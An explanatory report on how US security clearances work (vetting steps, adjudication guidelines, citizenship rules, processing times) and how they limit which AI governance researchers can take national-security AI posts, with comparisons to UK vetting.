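# Security clearances as a barrier to AI governance researchers entering national-security roles

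## What is a security clearance, and how does a person get one?

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, federal agencies grant clearances to their own employees, members of the armed forces and contractors' employees. They first examine the person's life, including family, friends, travel, money, drug use and honesty. Clearances matter to AI governance researchers, who study how governments and companies direct and limit AI development, because many of the posts that shape AI policy are in defense, intelligence and export control (the licensing of sensitive technology sold abroad). Without a clearance, even a researcher who knows the subject well may be unable to take such a post.

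Information becomes classified when officials determine, under a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that it needs protection from unauthorized disclosure. The level depends on the harm that disclosure could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants published by the research organization RAND, lists this harm as damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Job advertisements often add "SCI", for Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence material kept in separate control systems and compartments. A person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see any of it.

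The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons and the national laboratories, calls its clearances "access authorizations". The higher of its two grades, the Q clearance, corresponds roughly to Top Secret and also covers nuclear weapons design. The department applies the current national standards, which its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter or Special Nuclear Material* adopted in a revision that took effect in January 2018.

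### Vetting that is not a clearance

Every federal employee, contractor and service member goes through some form of vetting, much of which is unrelated to classified information. For most civil service jobs, the agency makes a suitability determination, which assesses whether the person's character and conduct fit government work. The equivalent for contractors, military personnel and jobs outside the standard competitive process, including intelligence jobs, is a fitness determination. People in public trust positions don't see classified information, but their poor judgment could do real damage to government operations or public confidence, so the agency examines their character more closely.

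The government also designates some posts as "sensitive", meaning that the occupant could harm national security by virtue of the job, with or without access to classified material. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* grades these posts as noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive or special-sensitive, according to the damage an occupant could do. Candidates for them face the same standards as candidates for a clearance, so a policy analyst may go through full national-security vetting for a job that involves no classified material.

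Security clearance rules do not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or other federal judges. Congressional staff who need classified access are not exempt when the executive branch vets them.

### Why nobody can apply alone

An applicant for a clearance must be a US citizen, have been chosen for a position that requires classified access, and have a sponsor, which is the agency or cleared contractor that requests the vetting. Individuals cannot start the process themselves, pay for it, or get a clearance in advance to make themselves more employable. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, so the government vets people only when a particular job requires it.

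The rule puts people from universities and think tanks at a disadvantage, because an employer has to choose a candidate and then wait to find out whether that person will be cleared to do the job. Choosing someone who already holds a clearance reduces that uncertainty, which gives former officials and contractors an advantage unrelated to their knowledge of AI.

Officials distinguish eligibility, the finding that a person can be trusted, from access, the permission to see particular information. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) says that, besides eligibility, a person needs a sponsored position that requires access, a need for the information in question, a signed nondisclosure agreement and any required security briefing. So someone with a Top Secret clearance who works on chip exports is not entitled to see files on submarine movements.

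### From job offer to investigation

RAND's toolkit divides the process into six steps: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, an initial screening, a background investigation, adjudication and continuous vetting. Jobs that require a clearance normally involve all six steps, but not every job does.

The job offer is conditional, and the employer may withdraw it if the clearance is not granted. The applicant then fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about their life, and usually gives fingerprints, without which the investigation cannot begin. Answering is formally voluntary, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) warns in the form's instructions that the government cannot complete an investigation if items are missing, and that false or withheld answers can lead to dismissal, debarment from federal service or prosecution. Applicants are supposed to write in their own words, and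 Walsh and colleagues advise them to ask the security office, rather than AI tools, for help with a question they do not understand.

The US government is slowly replacing the SF-86. In November 2023 the White House budget office approved its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) explains that the new form merges the SF-86 with the forms for public trust and non-sensitive jobs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, began using it in earnest more than two years later, starting with people already in the system who owed a five-year update of their details. In March 2026 DCSA told NISPPAC (2026), a committee where contractors and agencies discuss protecting classified work, that it had opened the form to 2,500 of these people in late February. The *Trusted Workforce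 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, instead dates the start to April and counts just over 300 completed forms by the end of June. The Council aims to use the questionnaire for every kind of vetting by September 2027. A first-time applicant in December 2026 should still expect the SF-86.

Once the form is in, the agency reviews it and runs quick checks on identity, citizenship, credit, and federal financial and law enforcement records. Based on these checks, it may make a preliminary determination, which lets the person start work before the vetting is complete. A preliminary determination that gives access to classified information is called an interim clearance. Agencies do not have to offer either and can withdraw them at any time. Failing to get one does not count against the applicant later,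 but a new hire without one may have to wait several months or longer to start work, rather than weeks.

The full investigation comes next. DCSA conducts more than 95% of investigations, and a few agencies, such as the FBI, run their own. An investigator checks the questionnaire against employment, education and residence records and, for higher levels, talks to supervisors, co-workers, neighbors and friends. The investigator may also interview the applicant, going line by line through any parts of the form that look incomplete or inconsistent. Most agencies still use a five-tier scheme, in which a Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation and Top Secret requires the more thorough Tier 5. A three-tier scheme is replacing it. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the rest are due to follow by the end of September 2027.

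Investigators do not decide anything. They assemble a file, including whatever speaks in the applicant's favor, and pass it on.

### How adjudicators decide

An adjudicator, a trained official acting for the sponsoring agency, decides whether to grant the clearance by judging the file against Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for national-security jobs across the government. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released SEAD 4* (2017), the director signed the directive in December 2016 after eight years of review, and it replaced the general guidelines of 2005 and a separate set for SCI. It took effect in June 2017. RAND's 2026 toolkit still treats it as the current standard, and no replacement appears to have been issued by December 2026.

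The Security Executive Agent's directive, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, has 13 guidelines, each with a letter used in case decisions. They are allegiance to the United States (A); foreign influence, which covers relatives, contacts and property abroad (B); foreign preference, meaning conduct that favors another country (C); sexual behavior (D); personal conduct, including honesty during vetting (E); financial considerations (F); alcohol consumption (G); drug involvement and substance misuse (H); psychological conditions (I); criminal conduct (J); handling protected information (K); outside activities (L); and use of information technology (M). For each guideline, the directive describes the concern, then the facts that may disqualify a person and those that may mitigate the problem.

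Adjudicators apply what the directive calls the whole-person concept, an overall judgment based on favorable and unfavorable information from the past and present. They consider how serious an applicant's conduct was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, how old the person was, and whether they acted freely. They also consider motive, signs of change, exposure to blackmail or pressure, and the chance of a repeat. They would therefore treat a mistake a student made at 19 differently from the same act by a 40-year-old last spring.

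The approach is more forgiving than a checklist but less predictable. Several minor problems can lead to a refusal if together they suggest poor judgment, even if none would have done so alone. A single problem can also be enough, even if it is old and isolated. An adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or approval with an exception if safeguards can contain a particular risk.

Agencies can add requirements of their own, and the polygraph is the best known. Most agencies do not use it for vetting, but certain intelligence and law enforcement agencies do for particular posts, sometimes with a medical or psychological examination. *Security Clearance Process*, the intelligence agencies' guide for recruits, places the test soon after the SF-86 and lists its likely subjects as crime, illegal drugs, false statements on security forms, espionage, sabotage, terrorism and the compromise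 of secrets. SEAD 4 bars an agency from acting against someone based on an examiner's technical reading of the polygraph charts unless it has other significant information. That limit does not cover what the applicant admits during the examination.

The standard of proof is the part of SEAD 4 that most affects people with unusual backgrounds. An adjudicator may find a person eligible only if the evidence shows that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Unlike in a criminal trial, doubt counts against the applicant, who must supply the facts to remove it. An adjudicator can therefore refuse a clearance without evidence of wrongdoing, and an unanswered question about what a relative abroad does for a living may be enough.

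The argument for favoring refusal is that wrongly clearing someone can do more harm than wrongly refusing them. The government can usually find another candidate, but it may never recover lost secrets, and SEAD 4 states that no amount of oversight can replace the integrity of the person who holds them. This argument is strong where candidates are plentiful but weaker where few people have the knowledge a post requires. None of the factors for weighing an applicant's conduct concerns how badly the government needs that applicant's skills, so officials can consider that need only through the exceptions.

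Applications and reinvestigations end favorably 98% of the time, Perry Russell-Hunter told NISPPAC in March 2026. He directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews contested contractor cases for the Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War. His figure includes people who already held clearances and leaves out anyone who never found a sponsor, so it is a poor guide to the odds of a first-time applicant with close family abroad. Many simple cases now get little human attention. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies used a DCSA service that automates adjudication when a file raises no complex issue. Applicants with more complex files wait for a person to read them. Those who are denied may have a right of appeal, which varies by agency.

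### Keeping a clearance and moving with it

For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders every five to ten years. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favor of continuous vetting, which uses automated database checks for as long as the person stays in the job. The checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. Clearance holders must also report certain events in their lives. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractor staff submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

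Continuous vetting improves security by catching problems when they happen instead of years later. The Performance Accountability Council put enrollment at 78% of the federal workforce in the quarter to June 2026, with the remaining gaps in public trust and low-risk jobs, although Walsh and colleagues describe the whole workforce as enrolled. The Council rated its own progress on managing risk as poor because improvements to continuous vetting are late. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that contractors want to know what happens after the system flags someone, and that DCSA was gathering more information on how it resolves alerts.

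A clearance may become inactive when its holder moves to a job without classified work. The holder's eligibility stays valid for a set period, traditionally two years, and a new sponsor can reactivate the clearance within that time. Researchers who alternate between government and outside institutions can therefore have to restart the clearance process after a long spell at a university or an AI company.

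Moving directly from one cleared job to another is easier in principle, because agencies are meant to accept one another's decisions, a practice known as reciprocity. It often works less smoothly, since agencies differ in the risks they will accept, and an agency that requires a polygraph will still require one from a newcomer who has held a clearance elsewhere for years. The intelligence agencies may reuse an investigation from the past seven years or ask for an updated one, and they warn recruits that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. Access to SCI requires a new nomination, and in March 2026 contractors' representatives on NISPPAC described the nomination process as inefficient and stagnant for over a year.

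Record-keeping also slows transfers. Agencies do not yet recognize one another's continuous-vetting enrollments, so if DCSA cannot see that a contractor's new hire is enrolled, it asks for another questionnaire. To fix this, DCSA is merging vetting records into a single repository and expected to close the remaining gaps, including those that affect transfers, by September 2026. As of spring 2026, the Director of National Intelligence's office was still developing a separate system to speed moves between intelligence agencies.

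## Which AI governance jobs require a clearance, and who may apply?

Whether a job requires a clearance depends on the employer and often on the particular post, so two people who test AI models in the same office may face different rules. The broadest guide to the employers is *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, published in June 2026 by Horizon, a nonprofit that places technology experts in federal offices. It says that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often Top Secret with SCI and a polygraph. Some AI work at the Energy Department, OPM, the Treasury and Commerce's model-testing center is unclassified. There appears to be no public count of AI posts by clearance level, so job announcements are the best evidence of what employers want.

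### What the secrets are for

Much of the classified material in AI policy concerns other countries. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, including chips, data centers, models and government policy. An analyst estimating a Chinese laboratory's computing power can start with company filings and trade data. A satellite image or an intercepted message may settle the question, but publishing it could show the laboratory how the United States found out.

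Export control draws on the same kind of intelligence. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad applies to BIS for a license, and BIS has to judge whether the buyer will keep the chip or pass it on. Even when the buyer's paperwork looks clean, an intelligence agency may have evidence that the firm is a front for smugglers or a foreign military, and a license reviewer without a clearance could not see that evidence.

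Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon also requires classified information, because testers must know the right answers, many of which are classified under the Atomic Energy Act. Even a list of test questions could reveal which steps weapons designers find hard. According to Horizon, the AI company Anthropic and the Energy Department ran the first evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a Top Secret setting in 2024.

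### Intelligence, defense, energy and diplomacy

Intelligence agencies tend to require Top Secret with SCI even for jobs with ordinary duties, because staff work around classified material in secure buildings. NSA has the largest formal role in AI security through its AI Security Center, which works with companies to protect their models. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence study foreign AI, and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, funds technical work that may include AI security.

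DoD has a wider range of posts. Secret is enough for many engineers and purchasing staff, while policy staff at headquarters commonly need Top Secret, often with SCI. The offices most relevant to AI governance include the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, and the policy office that coordinates its rules on autonomous weapons. Contractors who support such offices must meet the same standards. American Systems required Top Secret with SCI in a 2025 advertisement for a *Senior Export Control Analyst* to join an eight-person team that advises DoD's research and engineering office on economic security. In 2026 it set the same level for an *Export Compliance Specialist*, who reviews proposed transfers of sensitive defense technology.

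At the Energy Department, the clearance level a job requires depends heavily on the site. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and staff who work on weapons design need the Q clearance. Other laboratories run supercomputers for open science, and researchers there may never handle classified information. Horizon sees the weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified model testing, which would increase the share of the department's AI work that requires a clearance.

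The State Department requires a Top Secret clearance for Foreign Service officers, while requirements for its civil service posts vary. The department's AI work includes talks with allies over the chip supply chain, and NSPM-11 also requires it to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with those allies. National Security Council staff, who coordinate policy for the President, generally need a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. Few researchers apply to the Council from outside government. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a career guide from a nonprofit, says White House posts are among the hardest to get and that many go to people with long-standing relationships in government.

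### Two kinds of work at Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a high level of clearance for staff who work on AI chips. It advertised several engineering jobs with duties such as analyzing the specifications of computing chips, reviewing license applications and representing the bureau at meetings with other agencies. Applicants must be US citizens who can obtain a Top Secret clearance with SCI. The Department of Commerce set the same conditions for a more senior BIS engineer and for a supervisor of export-compliance staff. The department's *Senior Export Compliance Specialist Job in Washington, DC* covers end-use checks, which confirm that exported goods went where the buyer said they would. Vetting for that job must be complete before the person starts. An outsider may therefore apply to BIS without a clearance, but must wait for one before starting work.

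The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also at Commerce, tests companies' AI models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has advertised CAISSI jobs with very different clearance requirements. For an expert on how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, NIST would consider only people with a current Top Secret clearance and SCI access, because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". NIST listed no clearance for a researcher who would test specialized biological models, such as those used to design molecules, even though that work also concerns national security. *Apply on USAJobs*, NIST's December 2025 notice for a scientist to study how AI systems perform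 in real-world use, also mentions no clearance.

NIST advertised the cyber post under a special hiring authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, but limited the search to people who already held one of the highest clearances. The limit had a practical reason, since the expert would compare AI models' attacks with those of real adversaries, and a new hire without a clearance could not have started that work for months. But it excluded specialists who had spent their careers in universities or private security firms, unless an earlier employer had sponsored them for a clearance.

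None of this work is now open to outside applicants. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six CAISSI teams as "not hiring at this time" at the end of September 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that the center has lost staff, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A researcher without a clearance has therefore lost, at least for now, one of the most obvious ways into government AI testing.

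### Congress, research organizations and AI companies

Congress offers more work that doesn't require a clearance than the national-security agencies do. Staff on the intelligence committees generally need a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, and many on the armed services committees also need a high clearance. But much AI legislation passes through the committees on commerce, science and the judiciary, whose staff can do most of their work with public information. Aides in members' personal offices cover many subjects, and few need to see classified information. However, aides without a clearance cannot attend classified briefings, so a member may hear about a foreign AI program without the only person in the office who understands the technology.

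RAND and other research contractors do both classified and open work, so whether a researcher needs a clearance usually depends on the project. A RAND researcher may write a public paper on AI regulation without a clearance but need one to join a study for the Air Force. 80,000 Hours notes that people commonly move between these organizations and government, and working on a cleared project is one way to get a sponsor before applying for a federal post.

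Most jobs at AI companies don't require a clearance, but the companies need some cleared staff to work with government. Small Wars Journal describes cleared AI specialists, including Anthropic engineers, working alongside the NSA to test and harden commercial models. A company's policy team can negotiate over a public bill without a clearance, but an engineer needs one to install a model on a classified network.

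Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, asked for more when it advertised for someone to represent it in Washington. According to *US/National Security Specialist*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism job board, Apollo wanted a prior clearance and at least six years of professional experience, including at least three in US intelligence or defense. It offered $150,000 to $240,000 a year. The duties were to build relationships with officials, write policy submissions and explain Apollo's research, none of which obviously involves classified files. A prior clearance would still help, because officials can speak more freely with someone whose access they can restore, and former insiders know which officials to contact.

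The deadline an employer sets for obtaining a clearance is a good sign of whether access is essential or merely useful. One contractor's advertisement on ClearanceJobs for an AI security job required no clearance at the start but Top Secret with SCI and a polygraph within a year. The employer evidently had unclassified work for a new hire to do until then. A similar advertisement on the same site, for research on protecting AI systems, required Top Secret with SCI from the outset. Similar duties can come with different conditions, and some of the stricter requirements may reflect an employer's unwillingness to wait.

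### What changed in June 2026

Two presidential directives and one export-control decision in June 2026 gave the national-security agencies more AI work. In the first directive, the June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The three agencies also had to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to be covered by the arrangement.

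The order contains no provision on clearances, but it creates a need for them because nobody can build or run a classified test without access to it. Keeping the test secret has a security rationale, since a public version could show adversaries which attacks the government fears most, and developers could train their models to pass. The choice of agency also affects staffing, because CAISI can do at least part of such work with uncleared staff, while NSA mostly cannot. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, though Horizon's report of that debate does not focus on clearances.

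NSPM-11 followed on June 5. In it, Trump ordered more intelligence on foreign AI and told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical AI staff. He also gave OPM 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts the government could call on when needed. Special hiring powers can shorten recruitment but not background investigations. Small Wars Journal lists clearance timelines among the practical problems facing the reserve, which would be of little use in an emergency if its members were still waiting for vetting.

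Horizon advised candidates that month that clearances were "unusually valuable right now for immediate entry", though many relevant roles did not require one. Horizon was recruiting for its own fellowship, which gave it reason to stress how badly government needed people, but later events fit its account. In August, NSA was taking a key role in the testing program, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Both moves put more of the government's AI work under officials whose staff normally hold high clearances.

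The clearest sign of a staffing problem is at CISA, where about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Horizon had already reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff within a year. But CISA was rebuilding its whole workforce, with priority for operational teams and regional offices, and there is no figure for how many of the 250 would work on AI. The new duties probably raised demand for cleared AI staff, but no published figures compare openings before and after June.

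On June 12, BIS used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Until then, its AI work had mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them. Horizon suggested that BIS's responsibilities could extend to models if such controls became regular. Since BIS asks for Top Secret with SCI even for engineers who review chip licenses, a permanent role in licensing models would probably mean more cleared posts. There is no evidence so far that BIS has created any.

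Clearances may also spread into AI companies' own research. In December 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to NSA's request to pause research on using AI to break codes. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. NSA responded that it was not slowing technology down and was working with companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). If the proposal became a rule, some researchers would need government approval to continue work they now do as private employees, and their foreign colleagues would mostly be ineligible.

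### Who is shut out by citizenship

Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, even when the work is not classified. CAISI requires all its employees to be citizens, so a green-card holder could not have taken the biological-modeling post, although NIST listed no clearance requirement for it. Naturalized and dual citizens may apply, but adjudicators will look at their ties abroad.

The citizenship requirement excludes a large part of the field. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites. Some are now citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad, so the share who cannot apply is smaller than 70%. There seems to be no equivalent figure for AI policy researchers.

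Non-citizens can sometimes see classified material without holding a clearance. Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), an agency may grant limited access to a foreign national with special expertise if it has a compelling reason. The access is limited to a specific program or contract, and to information that the United States could release to the person's own country. The agency must also be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. Non-citizens who work for contractors cannot receive access above the Secret level. An agency might use the exception for a British engineer with a rare skill, but it is of little use to a policy analyst who needs to read across many subjects, and of almost no use to a Chinese citizen.

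Non-citizens have more options outside the executive branch. 80,000 Hours reports that many think tanks hire them and that some congressional jobs accept green-card holders, though competition is harder. AI companies, universities and nonprofit evaluators also employ them, usually subject to immigration rules. Federal agencies sometimes work with outside researchers too. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that CAISI was inviting AI experts to express interest in helping with its work, including as guest researchers and through nonprofits. It is unclear whether non-citizens qualified. People who take these routes can influence policy through published research and advice to officials, but they will not see the intelligence behind a decision.

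### How AI companies vet foreign staff

Foreign researchers at private AI companies do not need a clearance for ordinary work, but export controls can restrict what they see. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company may therefore need a license before it lets a foreign employee open certain files.

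On June 12, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, wherever they were, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US companies from the most advanced models, but that industry opposition kept this out of the June order.

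These proposals respond to a real security problem. An employee who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could give a foreign government the result of years of work. An unreleased model may also produce controlled information on request, so a company cannot protect that information just by restricting access to certain documents. The NSA said in December that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people.

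Just Security argues for vetting people in proportion to their access instead of excluding them by nationality. Defense and semiconductor firms already use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and under what conditions. An AI company could do the same. It would check most staff against government lists and look more closely at the foreign contacts of those who test unreleased models. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous vetting, which would borrow from SEAD 4 and add continuous checks. The company would also record what employees ask its models and what the models return, since a log of opened files would miss information that a model generates on demand.

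Companies have less power than the government to vet employees this way. California, where most leading US AI companies have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on an employee to disclose what it covers and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person under suspicion. Federal help could avoid this problem. Under NSPM-11, agencies may offer willing companies help with personnel vetting, and Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but an employee could lose access without learning why.

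Even good vetting would leave some people out. Nationals of certain partner countries can receive some controlled technology without a license, but Chinese nationals have no similar exception. Under the separate rules for military technology, US policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher, even one with a clean record, away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers. Just Security's proposal would limit that exclusion to a few roles, a much narrower restriction than the one Anthropic's foreign employees faced in June.

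### The United Kingdom

British vetting depends more on how long a person has lived in the country. Security Check, the usual level for government work with secret material, allows regular access to SECRET information and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to TOP SECRET, adds a detailed interview about the person's private life and finances. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the United Kingdom for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though departments can make exceptions. Security Check has no general citizenship requirement, so a foreign researcher who has lived in Britain long enough may pass it. But only British citizens can work for the intelligence agencies or hold certain other sensitive government posts.

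The AI Security Institute, CAISSI's British counterpart, has recruited on easier terms than most of the US employers described here. In advertisements from 2024 and 2025, it required a baseline check of identity, right to work and criminal record, and strongly preferred people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, a level below Security Check. It said each post's advertisement would state any higher requirement, and it encouraged people of any nationality to apply. A Canadian or Indian specialist in model testing may therefore be able to work there, even though US rules would bar them from employment at CAISSI. The institute also has about eight times CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News.

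## How long does a clearance take, and what does the wait cost?

In mid-2026, a contractor's employee seeking a first Top Secret clearance waited 243 days on average, or about eight months. The average for Secret was 197 days. DCSA presented these figures to NISPPAC in September, and ClearanceJobs broke them down by stage. A Top Secret case spent 20 days in initiation (getting the paperwork in and checked), 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication. A Secret case spent 21, 59 and 117 days in the same stages. DCSA does not appear to have released newer averages by early December 2026.

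### What the published figures measure

Other official figures are very different because they cover different stages, cases and groups of people. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, at 60 days for April to June. In *Security Clearance Process*, the intelligence agencies tell recruits to expect 9 to 12 months.

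The 60 days cover only the investigation, and for contractors adjudication now takes longer than that. The figure also excludes the slowest tenth of cases. In 2004, Congress started the practice of judging agencies by their fastest 90% of cases, and the Performance Accountability Council didn't count every case until its report for April to June 2026. The intelligence agencies' estimate covers everything between the conditional job offer and the final one, including any polygraph or medical examination.

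The Council's government-wide averages also combine contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, says this makes them significantly different from the averages for contractors alone. An 18-year-old recruit presumably has less history to check than a researcher who has worked in three countries.

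| Figure | Top Secret or high-risk | Secret or moderate-risk | Stages covered | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA, contractors, reported September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All three | All |
| Council, government-wide, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | All three | Fastest 90% |
| Council, DCSA investigations, April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | Investigation only | All |
| Council, DCSA investigations, April–June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days | Investigation only | Fastest 90% |
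| Intelligence agencies' guide for recruits | 9–12 months | Not given separately | Conditional offer to final offer | Not stated |

The best estimate of a researcher's wait depends on the employer. Someone joining a defense contractor should plan on around 243 days, and someone joining the CIA on around 9 to 12 months. For a civilian federal office, the government-wide figure is the closest available, but it understates the wait for anyone with a complicated background. That figure is also well above the government's targets of 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 days for moderate-risk ones.

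### Errors in the timing data

The main outside check on these numbers is *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a December review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors examined data that seven agencies were required to send to the Director of National Intelligence's office for April to June 2024. They checked 305 statistics against the agencies' records of individual cases and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. The timing statistics were worse, with 36 of 42 inaccurate, 14 of them by 20% or more.

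Most of the timing errors came from one mistake at DCSA. The director's office had told agencies to exclude the 10% of cases with the longest total times, then average each stage for the rest. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10% separately for each stage. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could therefore count toward the overall average but be left out of the adjudication average. This made every stage look faster than it was. The General Services Administration appeared to take 28 days for initiation, but the correct figure was 36. DoD appeared to have met a timeliness goal for contractors that it had missed.

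DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it for data from October 2024 onward. The mistake affected the reported times for 95% of the clearances completed across the government. The Council published the resulting figures in its quarterly reports, so the waits reported for those years are too short. The 2026 figures should be free of this particular error.

GAO also found that the official count started only when the applicant submitted the questionnaire. Agency officials said applicants typically took 3 to 10 days to fill it in and, if necessary, another 2 to 5 to correct it, so the count could leave out up to 15 days. The director's office said a new measure planned for fiscal year 2026 would include this time.

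GAO did not choose the seven agencies to be representative and reviewed only a single quarter, so its findings do not give an error rate for the whole government. When an agency's statistic differed from GAO's recalculation, the auditors could not tell which was right.

The published figures have remained unstable since DCSA's correction. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times*, a July 2026 guide from a job board for cleared workers, that the Council first reported 104 days for Secret cases in the last quarter of 2025, then changed this to 92 without comment. The 60-day figure for high-risk investigations is also doubtful, because the Council's main report gives 67 days for the same quarter on the same basis. Jones says the previous quarter's supplement also gave 60 in its text, so the number may be left over from that edition.

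### A smaller backlog, then a larger one

DCSA cut its backlog of pending investigations by 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The backlog fell to 98,000 in January 2026, but rose above 152,000 in April to June, according to the Council's supplement. The main report shows 121,000 for that quarter, and neither document explains the difference. Both figures are far above the roughly 80,000 the government wanted by the end of the fiscal year in September.

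Part of the increase came from continuous vetting. The number of pending alerts that needed an investigator's attention rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also sent more requests, some for seasonal hiring and some to move existing posts to a higher level. A first-time applicant now competes for investigators' time with these requests and with current clearance holders flagged by continuous vetting.

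Investigations nevertheless became faster. The fastest 90% of high-risk cases took an average of 157 days in July–September 2025 and 67 days in April–June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January–March announced the fastest investigations in over a decade. The Council has since warned that the larger backlog could slow them again.

Speeding up investigations shifted much of the delay to adjudication. Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser, told NISPPAC in March that clearing old investigations had sent adjudicators a large number of files, leaving a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases. DCSA was trying to close straightforward new cases quickly and expected adjudication times to improve by the following quarter. The September figures show little sign of improvement, with adjudication taking about four months at both levels.

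It is harder to say whether contractors' total wait has grown. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret for October to December 2025, but these cover only the fastest 90% of cases. The newer averages of 243 and 197 days cover all cases. Counting every case adds 15 days to the government's average for high-risk investigations alone, so the 16-day rise for Top Secret may be due entirely to the change in method. The 41-day rise for Secret is probably too large to explain that way.

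*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that agencies had missed their timeliness goals for nearly every stage. The average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

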